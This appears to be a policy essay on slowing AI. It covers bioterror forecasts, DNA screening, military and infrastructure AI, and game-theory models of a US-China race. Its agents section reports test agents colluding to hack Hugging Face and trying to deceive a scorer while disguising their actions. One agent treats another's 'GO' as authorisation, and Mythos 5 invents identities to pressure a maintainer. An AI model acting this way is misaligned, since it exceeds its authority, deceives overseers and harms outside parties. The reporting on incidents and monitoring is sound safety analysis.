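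Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, debated with specialists:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Additional chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Deaths per year at the present population | About 170,000 | About 3.1 million |
| Chance of human extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
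| Value of the future above which pausing science is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

If extinction is left out, the benefits of science far outweigh the harms on both sets of forecasts. In the model Clancy prefers, a dollar spent on science does about 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On the experts' forecasts, that falls to 48 times.

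The risk of extinction can reverse the answer, because extinction would also destroy all future welfare. The last row of the table measures the value of that future in years of the present world population's welfare. Anyone who accepts the experts' forecasts and expects civilisation to flourish for another thousand years should prefer to pause science. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years of present welfare to justify a pause.

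Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right, partly because the people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. Another reason is that there were only 14 biosecurity experts. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but warns against treating that number as precise.

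The calculation is about university science and applies only partly to AI. AI might deliver benefits much sooner than 74 years from now, which would strengthen the case for moving quickly. But Clancy also considers the possibility that the discoveries a bioterrorist needs are already published and that AI will make them usable. In that case pausing science would not delay the danger, so his model favours science however large the danger is. Slowing AI would delay it, however, so the same result could be a reason to slow AI.

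### Filters and DNA screening

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also covered measures that would not slow frontier AI development. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if models were closed, with safeguards that are hard to bypass, and the law required screening of DNA orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This is expert opinion about a hypothetical case, but it suggests that much of the added risk could be avoided without a slowdown.

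Filters block dangerous requests to a model, but a legitimate virologist may ask the same question as an attacker. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would then refuse about 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it could catch. Developers can reduce these refusals by giving verified scientists a less restricted model, as OpenAI does for cyber defenders, though a small laboratory may find it harder to get approved. Filters also do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

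DNA screening works whichever AI model an attacker used. When someone orders custom DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fills, delays or refuses the order. Suppliers bear most of the cost and AI developers hardly any, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. That may help explain why Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures.

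AI can also help attackers disguise a dangerous sequence. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs, recently updated to catch such disguises, on short fragments of AI-altered sequences. Two reliably detected fragments of only 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for new methods as AI design tools improve.

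On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy for researchers who receive federal life-science funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

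The burden on honest researchers will depend on how often screening delays harmless orders, and on whether universities respond to the penalties by adding their own checks. Nobody can measure that until the rules take effect. It should still be much smaller than the burden of slowing frontier AI, because most biologists would wait somewhat longer for an occasional order but still get every improvement in the models.

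Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close that gap, but about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so customers could still order from a country with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it abroad without a treaty. That would give foreign suppliers a strong reason to screen if they have many American customers, but not if they sell mainly at home.

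## AI agents in security work: unauthorized actions, armed forces and infrastructure

AI agents can attack a computer network entirely through software, whereas a would-be bioterrorist still has to do laboratory work by hand, even with an AI model's advice. In 2026, AI agents carried out several network attacks that nobody had asked for, mostly during tests meant to make the models safer.

An agent is useful in security work only if it has authority to act. An agent that is only allowed to read a company's logs can report an intruder at night, but the intruder carries on until someone responds. With permission to cut off servers and change passwords, the agent can end the attack in seconds, but it can also bring the company to a halt by mistake. Owners often grant this authority before anyone can show that the agent stays within it.

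Showing that takes a lot of testing. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in a share p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tasks without a violation, a tester can therefore only be fairly confident that the agent misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a day could still have a violation every day. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a violation, and has to start again when the model is replaced. These estimates also hold only if the tests resemble the real work and the agent behaves in them as it does elsewhere.

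AI agents can do some useful security work with little authority. In a pilot of frontier models in cyber defence, the UK Government let teams build their own tools for examining departments' source code. Much of that code was already public, so the teams could share it with AI companies after little extra review. An agent that only reads public code can't shut anything down, though it may miss a flaw or report a false one.

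### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The company left out safeguards that its customers' versions have so that it could see everything the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release carried out most of the attack.

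Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private collections of code.

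The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, recounts that within four hours they had a general way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained their answers.

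Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Non-malicious motives are less alarming than malice but harder to guard against, because almost any difficult task can give an agent one.

Several agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company without permission. Some of them then left. One stopped but continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

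METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact details, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

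| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace suspicious activity to the test but let it continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
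| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents and begins shutting down the test |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and isolated its test computers more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools during testing or reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions. The company expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also training models to ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. It paused some training while it made these changes.

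### Other agents out of bounds

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its cyber tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular gave the models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. A Meta model also reportedly hacked another company during a test. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public.

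AISI, the British institute whose cyber ranges the Astra models later solved, had an incident of its own in July. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters in order to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, against real people and organisations:

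| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

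Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it left behind, so the runs were not independent. Dividing 10 by 122 therefore gives a poor estimate of how often agents would do this elsewhere. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their sandboxes.

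### Two tests that disagree about Astra

In its next test, AISI also simulated the internet, using language models to generate everything the agent encountered. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra this way before the public release, again with the cyber filters off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

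Astra also asked for permission, often before attacking, while neither older model ever asked. It received an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Astra was at fault for this, but perhaps so were the people who set up the reply.

OpenAI's own results, by contrast, favour Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. One test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety documentation.

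Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different situations. Developers can train a model not to repeat known failures and still miss a related one. AISI says that finding new kinds of failure remains an urgent and open problem. Both organisations also acknowledge that a model may behave differently in their tests than on a real network if it detects signs of a simulation.

### Haste, misconfiguration or the models themselves

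Haste probably made the Hugging Face attack worse. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June and resumed cyber testing two days after the company's agents caused an outage, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. It's harder to say whether competition caused the haste, because OpenAI's reports describe poor communication and unclear rules about who could stop a test, which can occur in a company under no pressure.

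AISI made a similar mistake, even though it doesn't sell models or race other developers. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Slower AI progress would have given it more time to notice the change. OpenAI, however, already had warnings and could have acted on them however fast AI was advancing.

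Misconfiguration explains whom the agents harmed better than it explains why they acted. Anthropic's agents reached real organisations because someone had left a connection open. Mathur notes that the setup error in AISI's December test of the Astra models could not harm anyone outside, because the internet was off. Errors in the instructions can also lead an agent to exceed its limits. In some of AISI's July runs, the prompt wrongly suggested that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI adds that AISI had listed out-of-scope systems but hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

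These errors can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Five of the seven models took no unauthorized actions, though all worked under similar conditions. The behavior therefore depends partly on the model, and training can presumably change it.

An agent's behavior also depends on the instructions and software it runs with. OpenAI found after the incident that agents taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitoring may work less well on an incident OpenAI didn't anticipate.

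METR wants independent researchers to fully investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months. AISI has meanwhile tightened its control of internet access and now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In October it published an update on the remaining work.

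### Armed forces and the cost of waiting

In January 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that aims to give the armed forces new frontier models within 30 days of public release. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

If one army needs ten minutes to find a target and approve a strike and its opponent needs an hour, the slower army will often fire at a place the target has already left. Troops also learn a tool's limits mainly by using it, so an army that waits for a finished product will have to learn them during a war. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones and jammers within weeks of the other's latest improvement, so a procurement office that took two years to certify each version would deliver only obsolete ones.

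People who want proof of reliability before deployment can point to accidents with much simpler machines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust it. The Patriot performed a single task and had been in service for many years. A general AI agent does far more varied work, and if every unit uses the same model, all the agents may fail in the same way at once.

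A little algebra shows where the two arguments part. Let G be the gain when an agent acts as intended, H the harm when it exceeds its authority, and p the chance that it does so. Using the agent pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × H, or p < G / (G + H)

If one unauthorised action undoes the good of 999 proper ones, the chance of an unauthorised action has to be below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to establish. In an emergency, a proper action does much more good, so a higher error rate can be acceptable. The crew of a ship under missile attack may sensibly rely on an automatic gun that makes a mistake one time in fifty, because the alternative is to be hit. Navies have used automatic guns in this way for decades. An unauthorised action does much more harm when an agent is selecting targets in a crowded city. A single standard for the whole force would therefore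 be too strict for the ship or too lax for the city.

Advocates of speed are right that delays for testing lead to deaths, and the strategy's 30-day target may do little harm where an agent drafts supply orders that an officer checks. But the target is a weak basis for giving a new model control of weapons. Thirty days is hardly long enough for thousands of realistic trials, and an enemy will look for situations the trials left out.

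Intelligence services mostly want AI to read, translate and connect more material than their analysts could get through. A mistake in this work produces a false report rather than immediate physical damage, so someone has a chance to catch it. But analysts can check only so many reports, so a mistake is less likely to be caught as the system produces more of them. The same ability raises questions about state power over citizens as well as human control of AI. An agent can combine scattered records of a person's movements, purchases and contacts into a detailed picture, and do this for a whole population.

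### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the Pentagon sought Claude for "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused to allow two uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in February 2026 that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits, and it refused.

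In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation allowed the government to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products as well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government issued two designations under different laws, and that Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy.

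On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

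The Pentagon and Anthropic mean different things by reliability. The Pentagon considers a model unreliable if it refuses an order in the middle of an operation, whatever the reason, while Anthropic worries more about a model that acts when it shouldn't. Both are real dangers, and reducing one can increase the other, because a model trained to hold back when its authority is unclear will sometimes refuse a legitimate order. An army could prepare for refusals by testing for them beforehand and keeping a second supplier, but it would have a harder time undoing a strike that shouldn't have happened.

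Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the court in October to reconsider. They objected that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before issuing the formal determination, and so had found his reasons afterwards. They also warned that no developer can promise safeguards if the Pentagon may punish developers for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that the Pentagon remains interested in Claude Mythos for cyber security. On that view, the designation has made it harder for the department to get some of the best AI, even though it wants AI quickly.

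The military evidently found Claude useful. American forces used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to a report repeated in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. After the talks collapsed, they also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither report shows how much difference the models made.

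Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the judges had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits Anthropic describes. He also said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

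### Power stations, water works and other infrastructure

Operators of power stations and water works have less to gain than armed forces from adopting AI quickly, and nearly as much to lose. These plants run on operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that open valves, switch circuits and keep pressures within safe limits. Errors in these systems can do far more harm than a wrong answer from an office chatbot, because a wrong command to a chlorine pump can poison a town.

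In December 2025 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, the UK and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to understand what a model can get wrong, to use AI only where it does a job better than simpler tools, to decide in advance who is responsible for it, and to keep a person able to intervene. They say large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in a plant. They also recommend sending data out of the control system for an AI model to analyse, instead of giving the model permanent access. A faulty model could still mislead an engineer, but it couldn't operate equipment directly.

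The agencies also worry that engineers who rely on a model for years may lose the skill to run the plant without it, and that they will learn to ignore real alarms if the model raises too many false ones. Human oversight therefore works only if the engineers keep practising running the plant themselves.

AISI drew much the same lesson from its July incident, that good containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC has urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments in light of the Astra results. AISI advises organisations to get the basics of cyber security right, check external code, and hold their suppliers to the same standard.

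Operators claim benefits from AI, chiefly lower energy use, earlier warning of worn-out equipment and fewer leaks. Google reported in 2018 that an AI system had cut the energy for cooling several of its data centres by about 30% on average. The system controlled the equipment directly, but the AI system and then the local controls checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and staff could take over at any time. The following year Google estimated that forecasting the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead had made their electricity roughly 20% more valuable. That software only made predictions, and people or ordinary market rules determined what was done with them.

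Google evaluated its own technology in both cases, so the figures may be too favorable. They also came from narrow systems built for one task, years before the present frontier models, and a slowdown in general models would not have affected those systems. An agent able to run a whole power station might save much more. But before giving it control, an operator would need evidence of how it handles rare emergencies, and a well-run plant has very few of those to test it on.

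## Rival countries: what a slowdown by one gives to another

When a country slows its AI developers, a rival may gain, whereas a water utility that waits before giving control to an AI agent bears most of the disadvantages itself. The rival's possible gain is the main security argument against a slowdown. On this argument, China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and a slowdown would soon use up the short American lead. The country with the best AI will have the best cyber weapons and intelligence gathering, and perhaps the best army. If the United States slowed down alone, Americans would therefore be less safe, even if AI is as dangerous as its critics think.

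Some of the people who now want a slowdown helped make this argument. In a co-written *Wall Street Journal* article, Amodei (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish "a historic advantage" over China through faster development and strong export controls. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating such claims as articles of faith and ignoring evidence against them.

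### How long the lead is

Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is a judgement, since he can see his own company's unreleased models but not those of his Chinese rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the figure doesn't measure the gap between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses two estimates from the AI Futures Project to model a race between a leading country and a follower.

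| Source | What the figure measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | How far American frontier companies are ahead of Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project | How long ago the leader was where the follower is now | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures Project | How long the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI | How far open-weight models are behind the frontier | About 4 months |

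Public test scores probably make the lead look shorter than it is, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves and followers can train for well-known tests. The measured lead also depends on the kind of test. In AISI's cyber tests, the open-weight model was further behind in simulated networks than on separate tasks.

The lead in compute is much larger. According to an analysis in Anthropic's paper, summarised by The Decoder, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have more compute than these figures suggest, because they also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

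### A follower with less to copy

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It can read the leader's papers, hire its engineers, train on its models' answers or steal its code. If the leader halts, the follower can continue its own research but gradually runs out of things to copy.

Gan models this by letting the follower's speed be a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

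T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose the follower is six months and 100 units behind the leader, and both advance by 16.7 units a month. If 80% of the follower's speed comes from copying, it copies 13.3% of the remaining gap each month (δ) and adds 3.4 units through its own research (a). Once the leader halts, the follower slows to 10 units a month by the time it has closed half the gap, and to 3.4 at the end. It takes 12 months to catch up, whereas a follower that started at the same speed but relied only on its own research would take six.

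Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's two estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. If catching up would take a year, a four-month gap implies that 94% of the follower's speed comes from copying, while an eight-month gap implies 58%. If Chinese developers depend less on copying than these figures suggest, they would catch up sooner during an American halt.

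A leader that slows down gives up less than one that stops. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's main scenario, that is about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader has less time to respond if the follower speeds up later. Even if China refuses to stop, as the argument for pace assumes, it may well slow down when the United States does.

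### When only the leader slows down

Gan also simulates the danger to the whole world when the leader holds back and the follower doesn't. The scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Gan gets this figure from the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance that the leader's own development ends in catastrophe. Both are very pessimistic, so the comparison between policies matters more than the level of risk.

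| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if the other country's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
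| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

On these numbers, a leading country can make itself much safer by slowing down even if its rival does not, but only if its AI can protect it from the AI that the rival finishes later. Otherwise the rival causes the catastrophe that the leader avoided. A risk ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets the rival catch up at the most dangerous moment. The ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raises the risk to the world. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly cite this result against a domestic rule that considers only domestic risk.

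What a country can do with its lead also matters. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubts that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Gan's scenario partly supports that doubt. In it, both countries agree to pause for three years and the follower cheats from the first day. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts with more compute and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Losing the lead temporarily would be disastrous only if the follower could do something decisive while ahead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

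### A game for two countries

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses a simple game to question whether AI development is an arms race at all. Two countries each decide whether to build advanced AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds it, that country takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. But building may also cause a disaster in which both countries lose 10 units and neither takes anything. The average results for one country are:

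| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Only this country builds | Neither builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −10 | −11 |

When there is no risk of disaster, only the loser suffers. Each country is then better off building whatever its rival does, because it gets +9 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival does. Both countries therefore build and get −1 each, although they would have had 0 if neither had built.

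At a 50% risk of disaster, each country does best by matching the other. It should build if the rival builds, since −6 is better than −10, and hold back if the rival holds back, since 0 is better than −1. Neither country then has to act against its own interests for both to hold back, but each has to believe that the other is holding back. When disaster is certain, neither country gains by building, even if the other builds.

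If p is the chance of disaster, a country that builds while its rival holds back gains 9 − 20p units on average, so building stops being worthwhile when p exceeds 45%. That threshold depends on disaster being no worse than defeat. If disaster means losing 100 units instead of 10, building alone gives 9 − 110p, and mutual restraint can hold once the risk exceeds about 8%. But a country that expects its rival to build anyway should still build unless the risk is above 90%, because holding back would not prevent the disaster.

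Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a disaster at 30% and Washington puts it at 2%. Washington will build AI regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing will build it too because it knows Washington won't stop. Evidence that convinced Washington of a higher risk could therefore do more to encourage restraint than an appeal to goodwill. Trump's dismissal of disaster predictions makes an agreement harder for the same reason.

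Grace also built a model in which the players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of the other player's safety work also benefits the rival. That player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, which gives up any chance of winning but makes the rival's victory less dangerous. Grace considers her models too crude to settle whether to race, but they show that the answer isn't obvious.

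### What the racing models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. In this model, having more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks contributes more to success than skill does. The danger can also increase when teams know more about one another, perhaps partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must sacrifice to win.

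*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win.

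The same model offers some support for slowing first. If a firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. A government might make such a commitment by passing a law that is hard to repeal, but a speech would probably not be enough. When there are few competitors, giving each one more resources can also make the race safer, because each has more to devote to safety. If that result carries over to countries, restricting a rival's chips might both slow its AI and make it less safe.

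Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a steady rate g, as a share of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both are at risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard they face if they race:

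- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either one gains by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms can sustain restraint at a lower level of danger. A country that wants restraint therefore has a reason to fund safety research, even if its rival also benefits.

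Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can race for L months before its rival notices, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g). If the restrained pace is half of full speed (g = 0.5), six months of secret racing gives the firm a lead equal to three months of work at full speed, and the rival may be unable to win it back. Openness helps in this model because a firm that discovers cheating can retaliate, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once.

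All three models describe firms or teams, though Fudenberg and Koh think theirs might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments care about more than profit. A government that fears conquest may keep racing at a level of danger that would make a firm stop. But if it takes its citizens' lives into account, it has more to lose from a disaster than a firm does.

### Checking restraint through compute

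*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require all relevant companies and governments to take part. They would also need a way to check on each other. Compute is the easiest to check, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only at inspected sites.

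*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI and borrows from nuclear inspections, which test whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors can count the chips in a declared building but have to find an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers limiting how fast chips exchange data. With slow connections, chips can still be used to answer users' questions but are much less useful for training a large model. The report describes verification research as being at an early stage.

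Counting chips doesn't reveal better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same hardware. A country may also hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into data centres that serve its army or intelligence services.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

If both countries stop improving their frontier models but keep building data centres, the gap between them stays the same. However, a follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it catches up faster. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, while one that waits two years needs less than six.

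Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 units if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, both countries return to racing, so cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3.2 − 2.2q

This falls below 2.5 when q exceeds about 32%. Compliance is worth 1.5 units more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. As the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching it, and that costs more:

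| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

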